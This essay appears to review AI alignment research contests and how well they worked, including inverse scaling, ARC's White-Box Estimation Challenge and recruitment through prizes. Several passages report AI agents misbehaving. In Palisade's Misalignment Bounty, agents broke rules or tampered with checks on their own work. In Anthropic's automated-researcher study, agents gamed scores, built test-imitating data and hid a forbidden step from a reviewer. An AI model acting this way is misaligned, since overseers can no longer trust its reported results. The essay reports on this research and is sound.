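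All the judges were members of staff. The organisers had considered outside judges, but the contest aimed to change the staff's views, which outsiders would find harder to represent. The organisers expected most entries to come from people who already shared the staff's basic outlook, and they worried that they might overlook an excellent point written in an unfamiliar style. They suggested a length of about 5,000 words, ten times what the AI Alignment Awards allowed.

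Jason Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 submissions and six winners, who received $225,000 between them:

- Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won $50,000 for arguing that financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years.
- Quintin Pope also won $50,000, for arguing that human evolution is no evidence for a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly outgrow the methods that kept it aligned.
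- David Wheaton won $37,500 for arguing that there is less than a 1 percent chance, by default, of an AI that behaves well in training only to hide other goals.
- Zach Freitas-Groff won $37,500 for estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe from the record of comparable events.
- Michael Cohen won $25,000 for arguing that an AI trained to imitate people is probably safe.
- Alex Bates won $25,000 for an essay on how uncertainty about the inputs affects forecasts of AI risk.

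The argument about markets assumes that people who expect to be enormously rich or dead in 20 years have little reason to save. If investors believed that AI would soon lead to either outcome, borrowers would have to offer high interest rates to attract lenders. Long-term rates were not that high, so investors apparently expected neither outcome.

Schukraft cautioned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays. They had sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected, because clarity makes an argument easier to discuss. He added that he could "easily imagine a different panel of judges reasonably selecting a different set of winners". Losing entrants therefore learned little about whether their essays were good.

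### Whether the funder changed its mind

Readers asked how the essays had affected Open Philanthropy's views. Open Philanthropy replied that it has no single view on these questions, and that the entries had not changed even the judges' views very much. The winners were less worried about AI than the staff, which is unsurprising because the staff had asked for the best challenges to their own position.

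Several readers found this unsatisfactory. One had written a rebuttal of the essay on markets when it first came out and still stood by almost all of it. This reader could not see why the judges had ranked the essay so highly, or which parts of it others should take seriously. Because nobody had explained which arguments had persuaded the judges and which they had rejected, the reader expected most of the work by entrants and judges to be wasted. Another was upset that the list of winners made Open Philanthropy look less concerned about AI just as the problem was becoming most urgent, and asked it to put its actual views at the top of the announcement. Others asked whether any judge had revised a probability, and by how much.

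The last request was the most important. The judges may have changed their minds very little because the arguments were weak, because they already knew the arguments, or because people rarely abandon views they have based years of work on. These explanations have different implications for the funder, and the announcement doesn't include enough information to choose between them. Although Open Philanthropy had no single view, it could have measured any change by asking each judge to record a probability of catastrophe and a date for transformative AI before and after reading the entries. Even a small average change would have been informative, and a large change in one or two judges' estimates would have shown which essays to read first.

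Open Philanthropy gave a separate prize of $75,000, more than any contest entrant received, to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) for its report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In that tournament, held between June and October 2022, forecasters and subject experts estimated the risks of various catastrophes and tried to persuade one another. Schukraft called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

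Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, which ended five months before the contest opened. In December 2022 it had recommended $6.3 million in grants for FRI's later research, so the prize added only about 1 percent to the money FRI was already due to receive. The prize probably made little difference to FRI's work, but it showed everyone else which piece of criticism the funder took most seriously.

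The organisers were also trying a slower method, in which some staff worked directly with people who disagreed with them about AI risk to identify the main questions behind the disagreement. Entrants in the essay contest had one chance to persuade the judges and could not answer their doubts. In this kind of collaboration, a critic can learn why an argument failed to convince and try again, as the anonymous entrant P. did with ARC, and both sides can agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds.

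## Contests with a measurable target, 2022–2026

When Sam Bowman objected to the AI Alignment Awards, he was helping with the Inverse Scaling Prize, where anyone could check the answer to the central question by running a set of models. Later organisers moved further towards results that were easy to check, and in 2026 ARC itself replaced the builder and breaker with a score calculated by a computer. These contests were much easier to judge than the ELK prize, but to make the results measurable, the organisers had to ask questions further from their real concern.

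### Tasks that larger models do worse

Language models usually get better at a task as they get larger. Inverse scaling is the exception, where larger models do worse. The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize wanted examples because making models larger will not fix a fault that grows with size. Each entrant submitted a dataset of questions with correct answers, an argument for why the task mattered, and plots of how OpenAI's GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on it.

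Hindsight Neglect, one of the winning datasets, gives the model several worked examples in which people who took a good bet won and people who took a bad one lost, with a note on whether each decision was right. The model is then asked about someone who, for example, took a bet with a 90 percent chance of losing $900 and a 10 percent chance of winning $5, and won. This was clearly a bad decision, but the rule "whoever won decided well" fits all the worked examples, and larger models picked it up more readily than small ones. ARC had met the same difficulty with human labels, but here the organisers knew the right answer to the test question, so they could plot the failure.

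According to *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the paper that reports the contest, the organisers offered up to ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and one grand prize of $100,000. The contest had two rounds. First-round entrants received reviewers' comments, results on a wider range of models and early prize decisions, and could improve their datasets and resubmit them.

Reviewers could roughly read from the plots how steeply performance fell, but the prizes also depended on how important the result was, which can't be read from a plot. Eleven datasets won third prizes, and nobody won a second prize or the grand prize. The most likely explanation is that entrants could find tasks on which models got worse, but not tasks where the decline was alarming enough for a higher prize.

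The findings also became outdated quickly. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested the same tasks on larger models than the organisers had used. With ordinary prompts, performance still got steadily worse with size on only four tasks, and even that pattern could change when the prompt included worked examples or asked the model to reason step by step. On most of the other tasks, performance fell and then rose again as models grew. However, on many of the tasks the largest model still did no better than the smallest, and even the best model was often close to guessing.

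The prize therefore measured how a particular set of models behaved, as intended. No entry could establish the worrying claim, which was a forecast that the trend would continue. Even the later comparison is almost four years old, so it provides little evidence about current models.

### Paying for tests and for examples

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, ran the SafeBench contest, which had $250,000 in prizes for new AI safety benchmarks and took entries until early 2025. Benchmarks score models, but no score shows whether a benchmark tracks the danger it is about, so judges had to use their discretion. They only had to do so once per benchmark, and other researchers could then use the winning benchmarks without asking a panel.

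Palisade Research, a non-profit that demonstrates risky AI behaviour, paid for examples of AI agents pursuing goals that nobody intended. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, which collected entries between 5 August and 9 September 2025. Each entrant submitted a prompt, a description and an isolated computing environment, so that the organisers could run the scenario themselves with an agent built on OpenAI's o3 model. A language model then checked the logs for genuine misalignment, and people examined the examples and chose the winners.

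The organisers received 295 submissions and awarded nine prizes totalling $3,750: one of $1,000, three of $500 and five of $250. Broadly, the winning scenarios showed agents breaking a rule in their instructions, tampering with a check on their own work, or giving in to pressure from another system.

Rerunning a scenario shows whether the agent behaved as the entrant described, but not whether the behaviour counts as misalignment. The eight criteria also covered more than evidence, including whether the case could go viral, whether a layperson would grasp the threat, and whether the case was new. These suit a bounty meant to raise public awareness, but they favour striking cases over typical ones.

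Entrants could also keep refining a scenario until the agent misbehaved. Turtayev and colleagues acknowledged that this is different from finding misbehaviour nobody was looking for, and they did not test how much depended on the wording of each prompt. The figure of nine in 295 therefore does not measure how often agents misbehave. But the organisers published the dataset of submissions, which ARC had not done with the ELK entries, so anyone can now vary the prompts and test how much the wording mattered.

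### Estimating an average

In June 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine learning contests, opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Each entrant writes a program that must estimate a neural network's average output from its weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes.

In the opening round the network took in 256 numbers and passed them through 8 hidden layers of 256 neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds them up, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. Nobody has trained the network. Its weights are random draws from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and so are the inputs. In symbols, with x for the input and W₁ to W_L for the weights of the L layers, the network computes

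h₀ = x, then hₗ = max(0, Wₗhₗ₋₁) for each layer l

and the program must estimate the average of h_L over all inputs x, which is one number for each of the 256 neurons in the last layer.

The obvious method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results. Suppose a neuron's output has variance σ². The sum of N independent outputs has variance Nσ². Dividing the sum by N to get the average divides the variance by N², which leaves σ²/N. The typical error is the square root of this:

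σ/√N

So an estimate that is ten times more accurate takes a hundred times as many runs.

The error from ordinary runs can be roughly estimated for the 32-layer networks of the contest's next phase. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) is a participant's survey of other entrants' write-ups, made with the help of a language model. One of those write-ups gives σ² as about 0.04. The compute limit allows roughly 65,000 ordinary runs, so the typical error is √(0.04/65,000), or about 0.0008. Reducing it to 0.00008 would take about 6.5 million runs.

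A white-box method works from the weights instead, and in the first layer it can calculate a neuron's average output exactly without running the network. A weighted sum of independent standard normal inputs is normal, and its standard deviation s is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If the neuron outputs zero when that sum is negative, its average output is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. For example, a neuron with two inputs and weights of 3 and 4 has s = 5 and an average output of about 2.0.

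From the second layer on, the inputs to a neuron are no longer normal or independent of one another. A program can still treat them as jointly normal and carry their averages and covariances forward, but this introduces a small error at each layer. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, reduces the error by also tracking cumulants that describe how the distribution departs from a normal one. A full record for 256 neurons has about 65,000 entries for pairs, 17 million for triples and 4 billion for groups of four, so ARC has to compress it.

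In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) wrote that ARC's methods beat sampling on wide networks but break down as the number of layers grows. They were very confident that someone could improve the methods considerably.

### Scoring

A computer compares each estimate with a reference that the organisers got by brute force, using about 15,000 times the computation an entrant may spend. It averages the squared error over the neurons in the last layer and multiplies by a discount for using less than the compute budget:

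score = (mean squared error) × max(c, C/B)

Here C is the computation the program used, B is the budget, and c stops an inaccurate program from winning just because it uses very little computation. Lower scores are better. AIcrowd first gave c as 0.5 on the challenge page, but it seems to have been 0.1 in the next phase. A program that exceeds the budget on a network is scored as if it had predicted zero for every neuron in that network.

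The organisers count arithmetic operations instead of time, so that a faster computer gives no advantage. They have changed the network twice:

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width and hidden layers | 256 × 8 | 256 × 32 | 1,024 × 16 |
| Operations allowed per network | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Prize money | none | $50,000 | $100,000 |

If each weight counts as one multiplication and one addition, the budget allows about 65,000 plain runs of the network in every phase. The limit on sampling is therefore much the same throughout, and the phases differ in how hard the network is to analyse.

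Hilton and colleagues had promised at least $100,000. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) raised the total to more than $150,000. First place is worth $25,000 in Phase 1 and $50,000 in Phase 2.

Each team must choose one program for the final ranking, which uses networks that no entrant has seen. Unseen networks matter because a program can be tuned to the public ones. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a participant pointed to an entry that used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones, which would be very unlikely by chance. The reply was that the organisers run every entry on 50 public and 50 private networks to compare the two.

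Even so, the contest needs people to decide what counts as cheating. Hilton and colleagues warned at the start that programs could hack the operation counter, for example by changing the counts held in memory. In Phase 1, entrants could do arithmetic outside the counter, which counted against them according to the time it took. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) bans this and any other computation that the counter misses. Entrants may still bundle data files, but the sponsor can disqualify any file it considers not genuinely data. A person reviews whatever the automated checks leave unresolved.

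### Sampling wins the first phase

Hilton and colleagues let entrants use any method, but strongly expected the best possible one to avoid sampling altogether. The warm-up results fit this expectation fairly well. The best entries combined variants of ARC's cumulant method with small trained networks that corrected the estimates.

Phase 1 had four times as many layers, and its best methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd. Many entrants replaced random inputs with a fixed set that covers the input space very evenly, and skipped neurons that almost never produce an output.

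As of 7 October 2026 there were no official Phase 1 results to report. When Phase 2 opened, the organisers were still running the entries on private networks, and they had not decided the prizes. The closest thing to standings is jamesrahenry's survey, which describes the public leaderboard after the organisers' last rescoring in August. Some of the scores it reports, in units of 10⁻⁷, are:

| Method | Score |
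|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | about 6.5 |
| pranay212: evenly spread inputs | 1.23 |
| ely2sh: evenly spread inputs | 1.08 |
| kaileh57: evenly spread inputs | 0.97 |
| Team Puffi: evenly spread inputs, corrected by an analysis of the weights | 0.91 |
| Team Puffi: analysis of the weights, no sampling | 16.5 |
| An estimator that is told the true averages and covariances at every layer | 0.55 |

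The last row is an experiment that no contestant could submit, because the participant who ran it, trim_qewas, could look up the true values. It shows the limit of what a method can achieve by tracking only averages and covariances. The participant thought a score of 0.55 would have come about fifth, which suggests that a few entries without published explanations ranked above Team Puffi. The organisers removed two entries with scores far below any of these (0.015 and 0.00095 in the same units), and no technical explanation for them has appeared.

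Team Puffi's method without sampling was a big improvement on ARC's but still had a much larger error than plain sampling. On a matched set of networks, it cut the error in the last layer by 77 percent compared with a standard version of cumulant propagation. The team's better entry used an analysis of the first nine layers to correct a sampled estimate, which reduced the error by about 18 percent and helped on 34 of 50 networks. So the weights contained useful information, but in a 32-layer network it worked better as a correction to sampling than as a replacement.

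Kaileh57 also offered a proof that this kind of sampling can't improve much further. In an idealised model of the network, no fixed set of at most 66,048 inputs, combined with positive weights, can do more than about 0.02 percent better than the set several teams already use. If the proof holds up, further progress has to come from more efficient computation or from using the network's weights, which is the approach ARC wants.

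These write-ups have had no formal review, and small differences between them deserve some caution. Team Puffi thought that adding one missing group of inputs cut the error by about 19 percent, while ely2sh measured a gain of about 0.9 percent from the same addition. Ely2sh also found that just rotating the set of inputs changed the error on a single network by a factor of three to five.

For Phase 2 the organisers made the network wider and shallower, and said this was to make methods like ARC's more competitive. The change is reasonable for a contest meant to generate ideas, because ARC's claim was always about wide networks and entrants knew the setup would change. But it weakens the contest as a test of ARC's agenda. If sampling wins on one network shape and the organisers then choose another, a win for cumulant methods on the new shape shows only that they beat sampling on at least one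 shape.

ARC has said that if there are no adequate algorithms for random networks, it would like to learn this soon and give up on the project. No earlier ARC contest came with such a clear statement of what failure would mean. The statement would be stronger if it included numbers, such as a width and depth at which ARC would regard a loss to sampling as decisive. If sampling also wins at a width of 1,024, on a network shape chosen to favour the competing method, ARC will find it harder to attribute the loss to the setup.

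In AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026), the organisers still expected cumulant methods to win in the long run, and planned to build a strong sampling method to check this. Phase 2 closes on 17 October 2026, and the winners will be announced on 15 November, according to a participant's question on the forum.

### From the diamond to random networks

The estimation task comes from ARC's later approach to ELK, which needs a precise definition of the reason for a network's output. A good enough explanation should let someone calculate facts about the network's outputs without running it, and the error in that calculation measures how much the explanation misses. Cumulant propagation treats quantities as unrelated except where a connection has been found, a way of reasoning that ARC tried to formalise after 2022.

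ARC starts with random networks because it thinks their messiness remains after training, beneath the structure that training adds. Researchers who study trained networks can often explain only part of a behaviour, and ARC hopes to learn to handle the unexplained part first. Hilton and colleagues call this approach a bet that researchers can then adapt the methods to each step of training. They say that good white-box estimates are hard to get even for tiny trained networks.

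Even a very good score would not solve eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The task uses random networks, which have no latent knowledge to elicit and therefore no direct translator to distinguish from a human simulator.

The target is also an average, while ARC's long-run question concerns rare situations in which a system might undermine human control. If a network misbehaves on one input in a billion, and its output on that input is higher by 1, the average rises by only 0.000000001. Team Puffi's typical error, before the discount for saving computation, is about 0.0004, which is about 400,000 times larger.

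Some participants asked for a contest on trained networks, which would come closer to ELK. ARC replied that trained networks are harder to build a contest around, which is partly why it kept to random ones. Entrants who know what kind of trained network to expect can use a lot of computation in advance to fit a program that predicts the answers, and such a program might beat any method that explains the network.

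### The prize that ARC still judges

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set aside $30,000 of the prize money, a fifth of the total, to award at its own discretion. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) describe a $10,000 prize in Phase 1 and a $20,000 prize in Phase 2 for the method that ARC thinks most improves its understanding of the problem. ARC prefers methods that reason from the weights, and is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants or indecipherable code. Clever sampling can still win if it depends on an interesting observation about the network's structure.

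At the town hall, ARC said it would review roughly the top ten submissions, possibly more, and look for analysis that measurably improved the score. ARC therefore uses scores to choose which entries to review, and its staff then judge which ideas matter. This seems sensible, because a high score can come from good engineering that teaches ARC nothing. However, an entrant with a deep idea and a mediocre score may never get a careful reading. Team Puffi's method without sampling is perhaps the closest to what ARC asked for, yet its score is about eighteen times worse than that of the team's main entry.

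ARC encourages entrants to use language models as much as they like, and it ran the contest partly to see what the models could do with a well-defined number to improve. It was unsure whether it could learn anything general from entries that are mostly AI-written. Its guidelines ask contestants to disclose fully how much they used language models for code or the write-up. They also ask entrants who are unsure why their own code works to say so, for instance by noting that the explanation came from a model and that they did not check it. If the judges find dubious claims that the entrant has not hedged, they will trust the rest less and may skip the entry.

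This rule rightly makes entrants responsible for checking claims about their own programs, since they can do so far more easily than ARC can. Some have followed it in detail. One participant listed which sentence of a write-up was co-written with Claude and which reading of the rules came from Claude's advice. But the rule depends on honesty, and even an honest entrant can believe and submit a fluent but wrong explanation, which will pass unless a judge catches it.

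Scoring an entry does not require trusting its author, because a program that estimates the average well does so whoever wrote it. AI-written entries therefore add little to the organisers' work in a scored contest beyond computing time. In an essay contest, a judge would have to spend an afternoon on each additional fluent entry.

### Automated researchers and 28 people

A measurable target that lets anyone compete also lets AI systems compete without people. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) compared human and AI competitors in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, or in its fellowship programme, so the company has an interest in the result.

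Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of ten known failures, such as deception, flattery of the user, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. They proposed training methods, tried each on a small model for about 30 minutes, read the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents shared a forum and a leaderboard.

The score combined three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the percentage by which a method closed the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result, and then took the geometric mean of these percentages. A method that closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third averages 60 percent but has a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not win by neglecting one benchmark. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

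For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours, and the researchers then implemented the ideas. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. According to Anthropic, the agents closed an average of 85 percent of the gap on deception over several runs, while six people's methods closed an average of 20 percent. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

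The comparison favours the agents in several ways. People submitted an idea and never saw a score, while the agents could learn from about 150 attempts, which Chen and colleagues give as their reason for not treating it as a direct comparison. The best of 150 noisy measurements is also too high on average, by about 2.6 standard deviations if all the methods were equally good and the errors were independent. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that preserved the model's abilities scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat.

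The difference in cost probably matters more than the difference in skill. The researchers estimated that an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the hardware for training, and they paid people $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost at most about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours. At those prices, an organiser with a good benchmark has little reason to ask people for single untested ideas.

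The agents' leading methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to larger models. However, when the agents worked on only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise. The researchers excluded 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs for cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, some built training data that imitated the test, and some hid a forbidden step from the reviewer.

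An earlier Anthropic study of how well a weak model could teach a stronger one gives reason for caution about transfer. Anthropic reported that in seven days two people recovered 23 percent of the performance lost to having a weak teacher, while the agents reached 97 percent after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the winning method gave no statistically significant improvement on Anthropic's production model. Transfer was better in the later study, where agents trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to nearly the released model's scores, though only on the ten failures they were working on.

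Chen and colleagues contrast the tasks they chose with ones that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge. In a blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. In the later paper, they replaced that phrase with "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" and added "well-characterized" to the title. The later wording is better, because people choose the benchmarks and language models grade some of them.

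The method depends on getting a roughly accurate score after each attempt. For ELK, the available score is agreement with human labels, which cannot distinguish a human simulator from a direct translator. Five agents with 48 hours would soon produce reporters with excellent scores, but the leaderboard would not show which of them were direct translators.

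## Who entered, and whether contests recruited researchers

AI agents can replace human entrants in a contest with a score, but a research group that wants new colleagues still has to find people. If contests are a good way to find them, a contest on an open-ended problem could be worth running even if every entry fails. Some winners went on to do well-known work, but many other winners were already in the field, and it is hard to say what any of them would have done without the contest.

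### What the organisers were looking for

ARC wanted the ELK contest to teach people the problem, so it did not require winning ideas to be new to ARC. A student could win money for rediscovering something ARC had thought of a year earlier. This made the contest a reasonable way to find people who can come up with good ideas, though a poor way to buy the ideas themselves.

According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, ARC worried that good candidates were "selecting themselves out" because they overestimated how much experience they needed. Karnofsky thought a general technical background probably mattered a great deal for getting a job at ARC, but a background in alignment did not. He also hoped people who would never work there would enter. For instance, someone who persuades others to take up alignment research would do it better after seeing some of the work up close, as a donor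 learns from visiting a charity.

The AI Alignment Awards were also aimed at newcomers. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* said that anyone who could reason well about the contest's two problems would probably be a good fit for the field.

Slepnev came to favor recruitment only as he was closing the first prize, after turnout had fallen to ten entries. In the comments on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's last announcement, someone who worked on LessWrong looked through 16 awards and saw no winner whose full-time project was something other than alignment. Turner replied that he had still been a student. Slepnev concluded that it was better to spend money on "getting more people into the game" than on the best work. He thought this probably should not be a competition, since beginners need gradual rewards, and suggested a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring.

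Turner's case is weaker evidence of recruitment than it first appears, because he was already trying to enter the field when he won the prize. He had developed his winning idea for an application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, and then extended it for the final project of a statistics course.

### Who won

ARC's summary of the ELK results lists 32 people, one of them only as "P". Several had already won money for alignment work. Maxwell won a prize in 2018, Demski shared one in the final round of the same contest, and Ramana Kumar received one of ARC's retrospective prizes. Thane Ruthenis won an ELK prize and later received $11,000 from the AI Alignment Awards in 2023.

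Others were senior enough to teach, so the contest cannot have introduced them to the field. *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort* announces a fellowship that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with mentors, including two ELK winners, Beth Barnes and Victoria Krakovna. Barnes was also a mentor for the summer programme, which took applications until May 2022, about three months after the ELK deadline.

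A few winners look more like people the contests discovered. Sam Marks, who won $20,000, was a graduate student in mathematics at the time and later worked on alignment at Anthropic. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* lists Jan Betley, who received a $1,000 honorable mention. He was later first author of the 2025 paper on emergent misalignment, which found that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Thornley, a philosopher who won that contest's largest award, turned his entry into a research programme.

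Entrants who later worked on alignment are easy to pick out afterwards. But someone who spends weeks of their spare time on a difficult alignment problem is already much more likely than most people to end up working in the field. The contest may have persuaded some of these people to do so, or it may only have been where their interest first became visible.

The AI Alignment Awards also partly missed their target. Of the seven winning entries, one was by Ruthenis and another was an Anthropic research paper by a team that included an adviser to the contest. The two received $17,000 of the $61,000 in final prizes.

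### Jacob Hilton's route to ARC

Hilton is the person most likely to have been recruited into ARC through the ELK contest. He won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 with Holly Mandel for another, and by 2026 he was co-writing ARC's announcement of the White-Box Estimation Challenge.

He already knew the subject. According to *Jacob Hilton*, a short profile by the fellowship programme MATS, he has a PhD in set theory from the University of Leeds and had worked at OpenAI on training models with human feedback, scaling laws and interpretability. In August 2022, six months after the contest closed, he wrote in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* that he still worked there. The Alignment Research Center's *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, which Hilton wrote with Christiano and Xu in June 2023, lists him as a permanent member of the theory team, so he joined between those dates.

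Christiano had also worked at OpenAI before he founded ARC, so he probably didn't need a contest to hear about Hilton. The contest could still have helped both sides judge the fit, since Hilton got to find out whether he enjoyed ARC's unusual style of research and ARC saw how he reasoned about its own problem. This seems a more plausible benefit than discovering him, though a smaller one.

Barnes took a similar path. She had worked on alignment at OpenAI, and after the contest she led ARC's separate evaluations team. That team later became METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

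Sixteen months after the contest, ARC's theory team had three permanent members (Christiano, Xu and Hilton) and up to three temporary members at a time. Its 2023 hiring notice invited applicants to take a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles, followed by a phone call and a day of interviews. ARC also took visiting researchers for one to three months and expected to offer about half of them full-time jobs. The notice does not mention the ELK contest, but it cites ARC's matrix completion problems as an example of work suited to prizes because they are self-contained and well-posed.

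The Alignment Research Center (ARC) lists five people on its *Full-time researchers* page, and only Hilton is among the ELK winners that ARC named. People also come to ARC through personal contact. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a two-week visit that began with an invitation from Mike Winer, a physicist who is one of the five.

### Karnofsky's attempt

Karnofsky described in unusual detail what entering involved. He had almost no formal technical education, had never written machine learning code, and had not worked through a textbook, though he had once read an introductory guide to neural networks.

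He spent several hours reading the ELK document and several more looking for ways around its counterexamples. He then reread the parts relevant to his ideas, wrote up a rough batch of proposals and got feedback from ARC. After 10 to 15 hours, he did not think he was on track for a prize. After another 10 to 15, he had proposals that ARC would have awarded $15,000 if he hadn't been on its board, which works out to between $500 and $750 an hour.

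He said he had not found solutions he would be excited about as progress on alignment. He had wanted to understand the document well enough to find fault with it, and he thought he had done so.

His result supports ARC's claim that a newcomer did not need much background, but few newcomers had his advantages. He had talked at length with Christiano about AI safety and had asked many basic questions about a draft of the document before anyone else could read it. One of his questions led the authors to explain why some very simple solutions fail. An equally able stranger might have needed far more than 30 hours, or given up.

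ARC was willing to pay three times its basic prize for ideas that their own author did not find exciting. This also suggests that the judges were mainly measuring whether someone understood the problem and could reason about it, which is roughly what an employer wants to know.

### What other contests suggest about outsiders

Some research examines who wins open contests, but it concerns problems whose answers people can check. *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2010) studied 166 scientific problems that companies had opened to outside solvers, with more than 12,000 scientists taking part. Solvers were more likely to win when the problem was further from their own field. Women, whom the paper describes as further from the centre of the scientific establishment, did significantly better than men.

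This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that a physicist or a cryptographer will see what alignment researchers have missed. But it is weak evidence of how a typical outsider would do, because the solvers chose which problems to attempt, and a chemist probably enters a biology contest only when she has an unusual idea that might work. The companies could also judge a solution by whether it met their requirements, whatever they thought of the approach, whereas an outsider in the ELK contest had to learn ARC's way of thinking and then convince ARC's staff in those terms. That probably removes much of the advantage of coming from another field.

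Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) used data on 9,661 software contests to study whether more entrants help. Adding competitors made each one try less hard, because each had a smaller chance of winning, but it also made it more likely that somebody would find an exceptional solution. The loss of effort was stronger on fairly predictable problems and the gain in exceptional solutions was stronger on very uncertain ones, so a sponsor with an uncertain problem should admit many people.

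ELK was certainly uncertain, but the benefit of a large field depends on recognizing the exceptional entry when it arrives. Suppose that the quality of entries follows a bell curve and that entries are independent. The best of 25 will on average be about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 200 about 2.7. Now suppose that the judges' errors are as large as the real differences between entries. Half the variance in their scores is then error, and the average quality of the entry they rank first is

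2.7 / √2 ≈ 1.9

standard deviations above the mean. The judges would do about as well with 25 entries that they could assess perfectly as with 200 that they assess this badly. The size of ARC's errors is unknown, so this only illustrates how quickly poor judging uses up the gains from a large field.

Recruitment is less sensitive to this problem. An organiser who wants twenty promising people doesn't need to identify the best entry, and judges will select a better-than-average group even if their scores are noisy.

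### Contests and fellowships

A fellowship was the obvious alternative use of the money in 2022. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* offered $6,000 for completing four weeks of part-time training and a two-week trial with a mentor, and another $16,000 after eight weeks of research in Berkeley. It also paid for accommodation and office space. The stipends came to $22,000 a person, so ARC's $274,000 would have covered them for about twelve fellows.

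What a funder wants to know is the cost of each additional researcher:

C / (n × d)

Here C is the total cost, n is the number of people who receive money, and d is how much the programme raises each person's chance of working in the field. ARC made 56 awards averaging about $4,900, a little over a fifth of a fellow's stipend. Counting only these payments, the contest was more cost-effective if an award raised a person's chance of working in the field by more than about a fifth as much as a fellowship did.

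It is not obvious that a contest recruits researchers as well as a fellowship does. A fellow gets a mentor, colleagues and about three months of experience, while a contest winner gets a cheque and some encouragement. The fellowship's organisers thought many potential researchers were held back by a lack of contacts, peers or financial security, or by an unwillingness to take risks. A contest does little to provide contacts or peers, and it suits people who can afford to work unpaid for the chance of a prize.

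Neither calculation includes senior researchers' time, which may matter more than the money. The fellowship's organisers said mentor time was their main constraint, and several people in the 2019 discussion said the same about the whole field. Contests use this time too. If ARC, which had two researchers, spent two hours on each of the 197 proposals, including replies to entrants, that came to almost ten weeks of full-time work for one person.

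Nobody can fill in d for a contest without a comparison group. ARC could compare people who narrowly won a prize with people who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should be similar in ability and interest. It would need to check only how many in each were working on alignment a few years later. But the numbers are small. With 32 prizewinners and 24 honorable mentions, and about half of each group in the field, the standard error of the difference would be

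√(0.25/32 + 0.25/24) ≈ 0.135

or 13.5 percentage points. Only a gap of about 27 points would clearly stand out from chance. The comparison would also miss whatever people gained from working on the problem, because winners and losers both did that. To measure this, ARC would need to follow people who had considered entering and did not, and it had no list of those.

### The cost of losing

Of the 197 ELK proposals, 141 received no money. Karnofsky spent 20 to 30 hours and produced at least two proposals, so each took him perhaps 10 to 15 hours. If that was typical, the 141 unpaid proposals took between 1,400 and 2,100 hours, about a year of one person's full-time work. This estimate leaves out people who read the document and tried the problem but never submitted anything.

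Some people reported learning from the contests. One commenter on the Alignment Research Center's first-round results had spent a lot of time "fumbling down (what seem to be) blind alleys" but had picked up some basics of modern machine learning. A reader of the AI Alignment Awards results said taking part had been worth it because it forced them to read more about the problem.

Sponsors can also disappoint potential entrants by ending a prize. When the first prize ended, one person had missed the final deadline with an unfinished entry and was counting on the next round. A PhD student had hoped that future rounds would give him a reason to write up his ideas.

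The commenter who had pursued dead ends also wondered whether the experience reflected their fitness for the field. ARC had warned against reading much into a missed prize, but a beginner who has spent thirty hours on a contest advertised as a way into alignment research may well take the result as a judgment of their ability. Some promising people may have left the field for that reason.

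## Contest judging compared with peer review

A proposal that didn't win an ELK prize may have been weak, or it may have been unlucky with the judging, and ARC admitted that it had made mistakes. Researchers face the same doubt when a conference rejects their paper. There is some evidence of how much luck matters in conference reviewing, because the chairs of a leading machine learning conference have twice had two separate committees judge the same papers.

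### Who judges whom

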